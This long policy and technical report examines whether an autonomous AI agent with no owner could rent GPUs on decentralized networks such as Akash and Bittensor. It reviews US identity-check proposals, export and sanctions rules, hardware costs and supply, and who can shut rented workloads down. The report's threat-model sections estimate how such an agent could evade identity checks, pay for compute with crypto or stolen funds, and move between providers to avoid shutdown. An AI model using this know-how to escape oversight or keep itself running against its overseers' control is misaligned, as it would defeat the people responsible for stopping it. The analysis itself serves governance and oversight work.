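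## Does the law require GPU sellers to know their customers?

The United States has no general rule requiring companies that rent out GPUs to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024 but has not adopted it. Since November 19, 2026, a different rule has given some data centers reason to find out where their large customers are headquartered. Sanctions law also forbids sellers from dealing with certain people and places, even if the sellers don't check who their customers are.

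### The identity check that Commerce proposed

Executive Order 13984, of January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for theft and espionage, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no customer records, so a court order might yield nothing useful.

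The resulting proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. That description fits a GPU container on Akash, but probably not an inference service such as AkashML, because its customers can only send prompts to models that someone else has installed.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule would require sellers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. The payment details could include a crypto wallet address, according to the text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Customers could still pay in crypto, but the seller would have a name to go with the wallet. The seller would then verify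 the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If the customer was a company, the seller would also have to identify anyone who controlled the business or owned at least a quarter of it. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check.

Americans would not have to prove their identity in the same way, but sellers would need to collect details from everyone to work out who was American.

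The proposal defines a customer as an individual or an entity, such as a company. An AI agent with no owner is neither, and a seller could hardly form a reasonable belief about a customer's identity when there is no person to identify. Sellers would also need written procedures specifying when to refuse an account for lack of verification. If Commerce adopted the proposal, American sellers would have a legal reason to turn away an agent with no owner.

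Public comments closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists the rule's status since then as "processing consultation" and shows no later step. AGORA also lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The November 2026 rule did not change this because it amends other parts of Commerce's regulations. The proposal still has some legal basis, because the 2021 order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The president renewed that emergency in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). But the proposal's requirement to report large AI training runs came from a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

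### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that since November 2023, suppliers have also needed a license to send these chips to a Chinese company's data center outside China.

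According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover selling computing power over the internet. So a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them from a data center outside China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes part of that gap. A supplier now needs a license to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total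 processing performance (TPP).

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's speed but halves the number of bits, so its TPP stays the same. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,000, or 1 percent of the threshold, and a data center would need 95 such servers to reach it. TPP measures speed, so renting the server for longer does not raise its TPP.

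Suppliers must add up the computing power that a data center provides to these companies. They must also combine data centers that are "linked." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Independent Akash providers use the same marketplace but do not normally run their machines this way, so each would probably count separately.

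The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after its chips arrive, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

### Why this is not a general identity check

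The bureau expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) had already advised chip sellers in June to investigate customers' corporate structure and headquarters. Sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking, because "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. An operator renting out hundreds of GPUs to one company will therefore want to see that company's registration and ownership records.

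The operator has much less reason to investigate someone who rents a single server, because a customer that size matters only if the data center is already near the threshold. The relevant fact is where a company is headquartered, so a Canadian company can pass without anyone checking its director's passport. A rogue agent has no headquarters or parent company. The rule also concerns overseas data centers, so it does not appear to cover a GPU that has never left the United States.

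Some chip sales to China require stricter checks on remote users. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must verify know-your-customer procedures and give the bureau a list of intended remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. This requirement is the closest current American rules come to an identity check on people who rent GPUs, but it applies only to chips sold under those licenses.

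Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, so it would not have to rely on its power over the chips. The bill would need the Senate's approval to become law, and Commerce would then have to write rules under it. Those rules might include identity checks, but the bill itself does not require them for every GPU rental.

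### Sanctions, and the position in Europe

Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the proposed identity check would add to existing sanctions and export controls. American sanctions bar US companies and residents from doing business with listed people and organizations, and from providing most services to places such as Iran and North Korea. The Treasury can fine a seller even if the seller did not know that a customer was under sanctions.

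The law does not prescribe an identity check for GPU rentals, but a seller who skips one risks violating sanctions. Many online businesses compare customers' names with the sanctions lists and block IP addresses from embargoed countries. The Treasury also lists some crypto wallet addresses. If a customer pays from a wallet and gives no name, a GPU provider can check only the wallet and, if visible, the IP address. A newly created wallet will not be on any list. Sanctions are therefore a weak barrier to an agent with no known connection to a sanctioned person or country.

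The European Union and Britain have their own sanctions, and Britain can also fine companies that break them unknowingly. Neither appears to have a general requirement that GPU sellers identify renters. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems. EU law requires some online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them, which could apply to GPU providers but not to their customers. Money-laundering rules require crypto exchanges to identify customers, but generally do not cover a business that merely accepts crypto as payment for computing.

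### Who is the seller when software makes the match?

Suppose a renter in Brazil uses a wallet on Akash to lease an H100 from a German company with its own data center in Frankfurt. Under the 2024 proposal, probably nobody would have to check the renter's identity. The German company is not a US provider. Overclock Labs is American, but it is not selling anything to a renter who runs its software independently. The validators are not selling anything to the renter either, because they only record the lease.

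If the H100's owner lived in Texas, they would have to run the check, even as an individual with a single machine. Commerce considered an exemption for small businesses but decided against it because attackers could exploit those businesses. It estimated that companies would spend an average of 274 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, learning the rule, writing their procedures and putting them into practice. Few people renting out a spare GPU would think that worthwhile.

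The answer might change again if the renter used Akash Console, where Overclock Labs takes the payment and holds the wallet, much as a reseller would. The proposal treats American resellers as providers, and Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes duties for foreign resellers. But the proposal defines a reseller as someone with an account set up for resale, under a "formal business relationship" with a provider. It is unclear whether a lease arranged by two programs would qualify.

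Commerce wrote the proposal with conventional cloud companies in mind, and even they found it a poor fit. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a provider ignored "market realities" about who can access customer information. Akash is an extreme case because the operator of the Console website knows the customer's email address, while the provider controls the machine.

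The chip rule applies to the German provider because American export controls still cover H100s when they are abroad. If the provider supplied more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, it would need an American license. Overclock Labs would probably not need one just for publishing the software, since it neither owns nor transfers the chips. Under sanctions law, each company is responsible for its own dealings. Overclock Labs must avoid serving sanctioned customers through Console, and the German provider must follow EU sanctions.

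### The dispute over checking everyone

Supporters of identity checks want sellers to be able to refuse dangerous customers before the work begins and to tell investigators afterward who a customer was. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such checks in a plan for stopping dangerous AI training runs. The paper compares the checks to withholding tax from wages, which prevents many violations in advance, and also proposes audits and a chip registry because some buyers would lie. Identity checks have also hindered AI models in tests of whether they could copy themselves to rented servers.

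It is hard to decide how small a rental sellers should have to check. Al Ramiah and colleagues are concerned with very large training runs, and one threshold they mention is 10 to the power of 25 calculations. At peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform that many, and a server with eight would take 40 years. A check designed for such training runs could exempt students and small companies, but it would also miss an agent that rented GPUs only to run an existing model. To catch that agent, sellers would have to check customers who rent a single server.

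The objections become stronger at that scale. Collecting names and addresses from ordinary customers creates records that thieves can steal and governments can misuse, and some people have legitimate reasons to keep their computing private. Companies that commented on an early version of the American plan also wanted assurance that it would comply with European and Californian privacy law. The Commerce Department asked for ideas on how to verify identity while revealing less, but did not require any such method.

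Commerce estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was so wide largely because it did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It expected each customer's check and paperwork to take an employee 20 minutes. That time is a small expense on a contract worth thousands of dollars, but on a $5 lease it could cost more than the seller earns. Automated checks would be cheaper, though they might be easier to fool.

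Some commenters predicted that skilled attackers would get past the checks, for instance with stolen identities. Some probably would, but a check can still be useful if it stops less capable customers or forces others to take steps that investigators can trace. A more serious problem for a rule that covers only one country is that customers can go elsewhere. Commenters warned that foreign customers might move to companies outside the United States, and the proposal would exempt even American companies' foreign subsidiaries. On a marketplace such as Akash, a customer who faced a check at a Texas provider could accept a German provider's bid instead.

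## How much hardware does a capable agent need, and do these networks have it?

The strongest open-weight models need a server with eight data-center GPUs, which costs at least $11,680 a month to rent. Akash, the best documented of the four networks, probably has fewer than ten such servers. It has more GPUs that can run a small model, but they are not always available to rent. An agent can use a strong model for much less by buying answers from an inference service, but then it depends on the company that runs the service.

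### How much memory a model takes up

A GPU runs a model quickly only if the weights fit in the GPU's own memory. Their size depends on the number of parameters and the precision, which is the number of bits that store each weight:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 at 4 bits. Storing weights at lower precision rounds them more coarsely, but some developers now train their models to work with 4-bit weights, which keeps the loss of quality small.

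The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. It stores some intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so a history of 100,000 tokens takes up 13 gigabytes, three times as much as the model's weights at 4 bits. An agent can build up a history that long in an afternoon, because every command it runs and every web page it opens adds to the text.

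Most of the strongest open models use a design called a mixture of experts. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Nearly all of its layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. This makes the model faster, because the GPUs read about 16 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 500, but all 500 gigabytes still have to be in memory because the next token may need a different eight experts.

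### What three models cost to run

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Newer open models have come out since, but people can still download these three, and they cover the range of hardware a capable agent might need.

The rents below come from Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program*, an early 2026 funding request to Akash's community fund. They are the rates the company budgeted for twelve-month contracts. A month here is 730 hours, the average length. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exchange operator CME also used 730 GPU-hours for the GPU futures contract it announced in May.

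| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Size of weights | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | About 14 GB | One RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB | $0.60 | $438 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | About 65 GB | One H100 with 80 GB | $1.50 | $1,095 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | About 600 GB | Eight H200s with 1,128 GB in total | $16.00 | $11,680 |

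Kimi's weights take up more than 500 gigabytes because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

Anyone ordering today would probably pay more than these rents. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Eight H100s at the March price would cost $13,724 a month, and H200s normally cost more.

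Even gpt-oss-20b, the cheapest of the three models, is a usable agent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the developers reported scores of about 61 percent for gpt-oss-20b, 62 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 77 percent for Kimi K2.5. But most of those bugs are short jobs, and a small model is more likely to lose track of a task that takes hundreds of steps. None of the three is close to the best closed models of late 2026, which often finish work that would take a skilled person a day.

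### Renting a server or buying tokens

Suppose an agent calls its model 500 times a day. Each time it sends 20,000 tokens of history and gets back 1,000 tokens. That comes to 10 million tokens of input and 500,000 of output. At launch, Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens for Kimi K2.5 and $3 per million output tokens:

10 × $0.60 + 0.5 × $3 = $7.50 a day, or $228 a month

Renting the eight H200s would cost this agent 51 times as much, because a single agent would leave most of the server's capacity unused. When a GPU reads a weight from memory, it can apply that weight to dozens of conversations in nearly the same time as one, so an inference service can handle many customers' requests at once and split the rent among them.

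One server can also run many agents. After loading Kimi's weights, eight H200s have about 530 gigabytes left. The model's cache takes up roughly 7 gigabytes per 100,000 tokens, so the server can hold at most about 70 long histories, provided the software divides them among the GPUs. About 50 agents with the usage described above could share the server for the price they would pay Moonshot, so a group of cooperating agents could afford its own machine long before a single agent could.

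### What Akash counts as supply

Akash's published figures differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things. In *Akash*, a review of the network's year, Javed reports that more than 1,000 GPUs were on the network in 2025, but does not say whether they were all there at once. Overclock Labs writes that its incentive programs have brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs, but that running total includes machines that may since have left.

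The most useful numbers are quarterly averages from the research firm Messari, summarized in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. In the first three months of 2026, Akash averaged 58 active providers and 334 GPUs of all kinds, of which customers were using 84. Both GPU figures had fallen by more than half from the previous quarter, when they were roughly 790 and 200. In May, AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* gave a reading of 61 providers and 217 available GPUs. It is unclear whether "available" includes GPUs in use.

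| GPUs on Akash | Period | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 | Up to early 2026 | High-end GPUs ever added through incentives | Overclock Labs |
| More than 1,000 | 2025 | GPUs deployed, with no date given | Javed |
| 334 | January to March 2026 | Average capacity, all types | TokenPost |
| 217 | May 2026 | Available GPUs on one day | AMBCrypto |
| 84 | January to March 2026 | Average number in use | TokenPost |

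Claims about utilization, the share of GPUs that customers are using, vary as much. The abstract for Osuri's 2025 ICML talk puts Akash's utilization at about 70 percent across all its hardware. Javed gives 60 percent for GPUs in 2025. Messari's figure for early 2026 is 33.7 percent, although 84 of 334 GPUs is only 25 percent. Messari may have averaged the daily percentages, which can give a different result, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about the figure.

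Overclock Labs reports that between December 2024 and November 2025, average GPU utilization was 59 percent for H100s, 57 percent for H200s, 62 percent for the older A100s and 56 percent for RTX 4090s. At peak times, use of the three data-center models went above 95 percent. A renter who needed an H200 might therefore find several free one week and none the next.

Akash's revenue is also small. Customers spent $3.15 million in 2025, by Javed's count. Lease revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $253,250, down 45 percent from the quarter before. At $16 an hour, that would have paid for about seven of the eight-GPU servers that Kimi K2.5 needs, and nothing else on the network. (Akash's first-quarter report celebrates passing $5 million in compute spending, but that is the total for the network's whole history.)

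Deployment counts can be a misleading measure of demand from AI agents. Javed reports that customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024, and interprets this as a sign of agents renting machines for short tasks. But new leases rose by only 2 percent, to 126,025. If each deployment led to at most one lease, 96 percent of deployments never ran on anyone's machine. A spam attack in March 2025, which Javed also mentions, may account for some of these.

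New leases grew to 43,540 in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue fell. That works out to less than $6 in revenue per new lease, compared with about $25 in 2025. MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026), a reposted analysis of the same Messari data, suggests that customers have moved to smaller or cheaper jobs. Some of those jobs are agents. In late March, a community developer launched Akash Agents, a site that installs the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes with one click, and TokenPost reports that daily leases picked up afterward. The agent software runs on Akash and gets its answers from AkashML, so each agent doesn't need its own GPU.

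### Who pays for the best chips

Akash's supply of data-center GPUs depends partly on subsidies. In a funding proposal, Overclock Labs warned that contracts for many of these machines were about to end and that the GPUs would leave the network unless the community fund paid to keep them. It wanted to renew 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s for a year, at a total cost of $1.67 million. Lease revenue across the whole network was then about $1 million a year. The request probably passed, because TokenPost lists support for GPU capacity among the proposals that token holders approved that quarter.

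To help pay for the renewals, the company dropped a plan to add 32 B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, at $3.80 an hour each. It had found B200s scarce and expensive. It also bought time on only eight RTX 5090s because few customers wanted them.

If the 64 H200s are all in eight-GPU servers, Akash has eight machines of the kind that Kimi K2.5 needs, and perhaps a few more from providers outside the program. AkashML uses some of the subsidized GPUs and was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in the first quarter, according to Akash's report. That volume would be enough for about 160 agents like the example above, though not necessarily with a model as strong as Kimi.

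A large model could also run from ordinary computer memory, which Akash has plenty of. In early 2026 its providers had 66.5 terabytes, and customers were using about 8 percent of it. A mixture-of-experts model can run this way on a normal processor because each token needs only a small part of the weights. A good server reads about 460 gigabytes per second from memory. At 16 gigabytes per token, Kimi could produce at most 29 tokens per second, and in practice perhaps a third of that. Reading input would be the bigger problem. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a processor, 10 million tokens of input would take 28 hours. Keeping the cache between calls would help a lot, but the server would still suit one agent that can wait better than a group of busy ones. The model would also need more than 600 gigabytes of memory in a single machine, and the network's totals don't show how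 many providers have that.

### What happened when reviewers tried to rent

Nanos and colleagues could not rent an H100 or H200 on Akash when they tested it for the second edition of a rating of GPU clouds, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2025. The test probably took place that autumn. At the time, Akash's site listed 64 active providers and seemed to have many consumer GPUs. The reviewers also tried the AMD MI100, an older data-center chip, and Nvidia's 3080 and 4090 consumer cards. They waited a few hours for a bid on the 4090, got none and gave up. They rated Akash "underperforming" and concluded that it was "basically not ready for any workloads," though they thought it could improve quickly if it fixed a few problems, including the lack of modern GPUs.

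This happened in the same year that Akash's H200s were supposedly idle 43 percent of the time and its 4090s 44 percent. The H200 figure is compatible with what the reviewers found, since a yearly average doesn't show how many cards were free on a particular afternoon. The 4090 is harder to explain, because providers with a free card usually bid within two minutes. The cards may have been reserved for other customers, or their owners may have wanted more than the reviewers offered. The published review doesn't give the maximum price, and it describes only one attempt.

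Later evidence makes it more credible that the best chips are scarce, but it does not support the conclusion that Akash is useless. Customers took out tens of thousands of leases in the first quarter of 2026, mostly for cheap machines, although the number of GPUs fell by more than half over the same period. If the test were repeated with Akash's new screening tool, it might end sooner, with a clear message that no H200 was free.

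Even when a machine is available, its advertised capacity can also overstate what a renter gets. Li and colleagues, who are promoting their own unit of computing power, list three reasons: slow connections between chips, machines that overheat or break down, and owners who exaggerate. Their test site in Shanghai has ten servers with eight GPUs each. By their measure, those 80 GPUs are equivalent to 59.5 H100s.

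GPU owners currently have better places to sell. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in H100 prices to a surge in demand from companies such as Anthropic and from users of open models, and reports that on-demand GPUs had sold out. In August, the head of CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, said its capacity was also sold out. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that customers had signed contracts for $104 billion of future service, about 20,000 times as much as anyone has ever spent on Akash. A provider with H200s can sign one of these customers for a year or more instead of bidding on orders from strangers.

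Akash hopes that advance sales will attract more of them. Bacudo (2026), in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*, describes a planned market where buyers will reserve GPUs for whole calendar months at a fixed price set through daily auctions. The contracts will cover servers with eight B300s, Nvidia's newer data-center chip, as well as H200s and the RTX Pro 6000. During the month, Akash's validators will check each lease every hour, and if a provider stops serving, the system will look for a replacement on the ordinary market.

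Certified participants will be able to try the market in the first quarter of 2027, and Akash expects to open it to the public in the second quarter. If it works, an agent with enough money could reserve a server months ahead and would not have to find a replacement itself if the server broke down. But the replacement would have to come from the same ordinary market in which Nanos and colleagues found no H200s. The plan gives providers a reason to add GPUs, but it does not yet include any additional ones.

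### Supply on the other networks

Golem and Render would add little for an agent that needs a data-center GPU. If the network's rules allowed the job, a consumer card from either could hold gpt-oss-20b but not the larger models.

Bittensor probably has more hardware than Akash. In mid-2025, Chutes reported handling around 100 billion tokens a day, nearly 60 times what AkashML handled through OpenRouter early the next year, and Lium and Targon rented out H100s and H200s directly. Much of this supply depended on Bittensor's token rewards, so figures from before those rewards halved in December 2025 may overstate what miners still offer. An agent that wanted its own server would have a better chance of getting one on Lium or Targon than on Akash, but it would be renting through a company's website.

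Some networks have announced far larger numbers, which are doubtful unless someone has tested the machines. In April 2024, io.net's public count of connected GPUs reportedly fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000 after people had registered fake machines to collect rewards.

### Splitting a model across home computers

In theory, an agent that can't find an eight-GPU server could combine many small cards. Kimi K2.5 would fit on 24 RTX 5090s, with about 25 gigabytes of weights on each and some room for the cache. Akash's Homenode program is recruiting people who own such cards.

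The connections between homes are too slow for this to work well. The GPUs in an H200 server can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second. A home connection that uploads 40 megabits (5 megabytes) per second is 180,000 times slower. Distance also adds a delay of roughly 30 milliseconds between two homes in the same part of the world.

Inside a server, the usual method divides every layer of the model among all the GPUs, which then combine their results about twice per layer. Kimi has 61 layers, so it would need about 122 exchanges for each token. At 30 milliseconds each, one token would take 3.7 seconds even with unlimited bandwidth.

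It is better to give each home a block of consecutive layers. The first computer runs its layers and passes the result to the second, and so on down the line:

24 × 0.03 seconds = 0.72 seconds per token

The chain would produce 1.4 tokens per second, or 120,000 a day, but the agent in the earlier example needs 500,000. A small model can draft the next few tokens and the large one can check them all in a single pass, which might triple the speed. The chain can also process several conversations at once, since each computer is otherwise idle most of the time. That raises the total output but does not make any one conversation faster.

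Bandwidth limits reading speed. Each computer passes on about 14 kilobytes per token, so 20,000 tokens of history come to 287 megabytes, which takes almost a minute to upload. The computers can overlap this work by sending the data in pieces, but 500 such calls a day would still take eight hours unless they cached most of the history.

Measured speeds are in the same range. Petals is a research project that lets volunteers share a model this way. In 2022, it ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America at just under one token per second. Its developers later reported up to six tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, a smaller model.

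A chain also breaks whenever one of its members goes offline. If each of 24 home computers is online 99 percent of the time, all 24 are online together only 79 percent of the time. Akash's report says Homenode is more resilient than a data center because homes in Seoul and Frankfurt keep running when a site elsewhere comes under attack. That is true if each home runs a complete small model and requests can go to any of them, which is how Akash intends to use these cards. If a single model is split across all the homes, each added home makes an outage more likely.

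It isn't much cheaper either. At Overclock Labs' rates, 24 RTX 5090s cost $14.40 an hour, while eight H200s, which would run the same model many times faster, cost $16.

### Training over the internet

Training can tolerate slower connections than inference can, because the computers don't have to exchange data for every token. With the method most of these projects use, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The sites then exchange only their changes to the weights, average them and resume training. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the changes come to 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would take eight hours to upload over a home connection. Compressing them by a factor of 100 cuts that to about five minutes.

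Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is the largest model known to have been trained from scratch in this way by early 2026. Templar, a Bittensor subnet that miners can join without permission, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Before that, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents in 2024, and Nous Research began training a 40-billion-parameter model in 2025. Each participant in the Covenant run needed a server with eight B200s rather than a gaming computer, because every site had to hold the whole model and train it at a useful speed.

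The result was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each training token, the run needed:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ calculations

Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5, needed about six times as many. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the 88 H100s and H200s that Overclock Labs wanted to keep on Akash would take more than five months to repeat the Covenant run. That would cost about $620,000 at the proposal's rates, and the model would still be much weaker than one that anyone can download for free. Allen and colleagues observe that projects of this kind have mostly tried to show that decentralized training is feasible, and have done little to compare its cost with that of ordinary training.

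Improving an existing model takes much less computing power. In May 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, which it made by further training QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' GPUs around the world generated attempted solutions to mathematics and programming problems, software checked them, and a central group of GPUs adjusted the weights to make correct solutions more likely. The volunteers' GPUs could work independently for long stretches, but they needed new weights after each round of training, and sending out the 62 gigabytes took about 14 minutes. The finished model was slightly better than the original at mathematics and programming.

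An agent with one rented server could do something similar on a smaller scale by training a small set of additional weights on examples of a task it performs often, which might make it more reliable at that task. To become much more capable in general, it would do better to wait for the next open-weight model, provided it could rent enough memory to run it.

### How many agents, and for how long?

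An agent's income limits how long it could run on these networks. The blog-writing agent that earned about $200 in a week would make $867 a month if it kept that up. That would pay for a full month of gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090, 24 days of gpt-oss-120b on an H100, or 54 hours of Kimi K2.5 on the server it needs. Using Kimi through an inference service for a month would cost less than a third of that income, leaving plenty for a small server to run the agent's software.

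The number of free GPUs limits how many copies of a model can run. In early 2026, Akash had about 250 idle GPUs of all types, so it could have held at most a couple of hundred copies of a small model. The reviewers' failure to get a 4090 suggests the real number was lower. For gpt-oss-120b, the relevant supply is the 120 subsidized data-center GPUs, assuming the A100s are the 80-gigabyte version. At the utilization Overclock Labs reports, about 50 of these would be free on an average day. For Kimi K2.5, the relevant supply is eight servers, of which three or four would be free on average and perhaps none at a busy time.

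Three available servers could still support about 150 agents sharing them, for about $35,000 a month. A group with stolen funds or a wealthy backer could pay that for a long time, but it would have to be ready to move elsewhere, since more than half of Akash's GPUs disappeared in a single quarter. It could not grow much further on Akash at any price, because the network would run out of H200s after a few more orders.

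## Who can still shut a rented workload down?

A provider can stop a rented program at any moment, because the program runs on the provider's computer. Whoever owns the building or supplies the internet connection can do the same. Other companies control the renter's account, the files needed to restart the program, or the rewards that keep some providers in business. The renter can replace most of these parties, but usually only after the program has stopped.

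| Who | What they can stop | How fast | What the renter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The program and anything stored on the machine | At once, unless the lease includes a notice period | Lease from another provider |
| Data center | Every machine the provider keeps there | At once, perhaps after a warning letter | Lease from a provider in another building |
| Internet carrier | Traffic to and from the machine | At once, or about a day after a complaint | Lease from a provider on another network |
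| Console or rental website | The account, and usually the programs ordered through it | At once | On Akash, order with a wallet; elsewhere, find another company |
| Host of container images or weights | New starts, but not programs already running | At the next download | Use another copy of the files |
| Subnet owner | The website and tests, and indirectly the miners' income | At once for the website, more slowly for the miners | Use another subnet |

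### What a provider can do

An Akash provider can end a lease with one transaction, which also terminates the renter's program. Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management* explains that the provider cannot close the renter's deployment or take the rest of the deposit. The deployment pauses, and the renter can reopen bidding with another transaction.

Until June 2026, a provider who wanted a machine back had to cut the renter off without warning or wait for the renter to leave. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* describes a new option, a notice period of one hour to 30 days. A renter can require a minimum period in the order, and only providers who offer at least that much can bid. If the two sides agree on 24 hours and the provider gives notice at noon on Monday, the blockchain will reject any attempt by the provider to close the lease before noon on Tuesday. The renter keeps paying in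 the meantime. If the renter's money runs out on Monday evening, the lease ends then.

The notice period protects renters only if the provider honors it, because a blockchain can reject a transaction but can't keep a server switched on. A provider who switched the server off early could keep collecting payment until the renter noticed and closed the lease. Providers also have to opt in, according to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, so a renter who insists on notice will probably get fewer bids.

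A program can also keep running by accident after the chain has recorded the end of its lease. Akash warns providers about these "dangling deployments," which happen when a message fails to arrive. They should be rare, but they mean that a closed lease does not prove that the program has stopped, so someone has to check the machine.

Providers can refuse particular programs too. Akash Network's *Operations* lists blocking specific container images among a provider's ordinary tasks, and providers can read the image names in each renter's manifest. Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* began meeting in December 2022 to give providers more control over what they host. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) later proposed a shared database of known offending applications, sorted by region, that each provider could adapt to its own rules. Akash still lists the proposal as a draft,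 with a target date of December 31, 2026. Such a database would be most useful against software with no innocent use. A rogue agent might run the same open-source agent software as hundreds of ordinary customers, and a provider could hardly block all of them.

An Akash provider can remove one program and leave the others running. A node operator on the Internet Computer has less choice, because several machines run each canister together. In *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation*, a thread on that network's forum, one participant argued that an operator could not reasonably comply with a copyright demand unless the network's voting system acted on it.

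There is little public evidence of how often providers remove abusive renters. None of the four networks seems to publish a count of complaints or removals, and there is no well-documented case of a provider on any of them evicting a rogue agent. Akash may produce better evidence. Since June it has shown renters why a lease ended, because many renters blamed the provider when their own money had run out or their own program had failed, according to Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024). Providers who give notice must also record a reason on the blockchain. Researchers could count those reasons, though providers choose which one to give.

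### Data centers, and what happened at Hetzner

Many providers keep their machines in someone else's building or rent them from a larger company, and are bound by that company's terms. The best example of a host enforcing such terms against a decentralized network involves validators rather than GPUs. In early November 2022, the German hosting company Hetzner blocked Solana activity on its servers. Its terms of service prohibited crypto activity, and validators said they had received letters demanding that they remove the software, according to ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers*.

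More than 1,000 Solana validators went offline when Hetzner blocked access to its servers, The Block reported in *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. They held 22 percent of the stake that gives validators their votes. Solana kept running, because it stalls only if more than a third of the stake goes offline, leaving less than the two-thirds needed to agree on new blocks. Hetzner's decision took offline about two-thirds of the stake needed to stall the network.

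The individual validators had no such margin. Their servers stopped, and neither they nor the people who had staked tokens with them earned anything until the validators moved to another host. CryptoPotato, a crypto news site, reported a day after the block that many were already running again at rival cloud companies.

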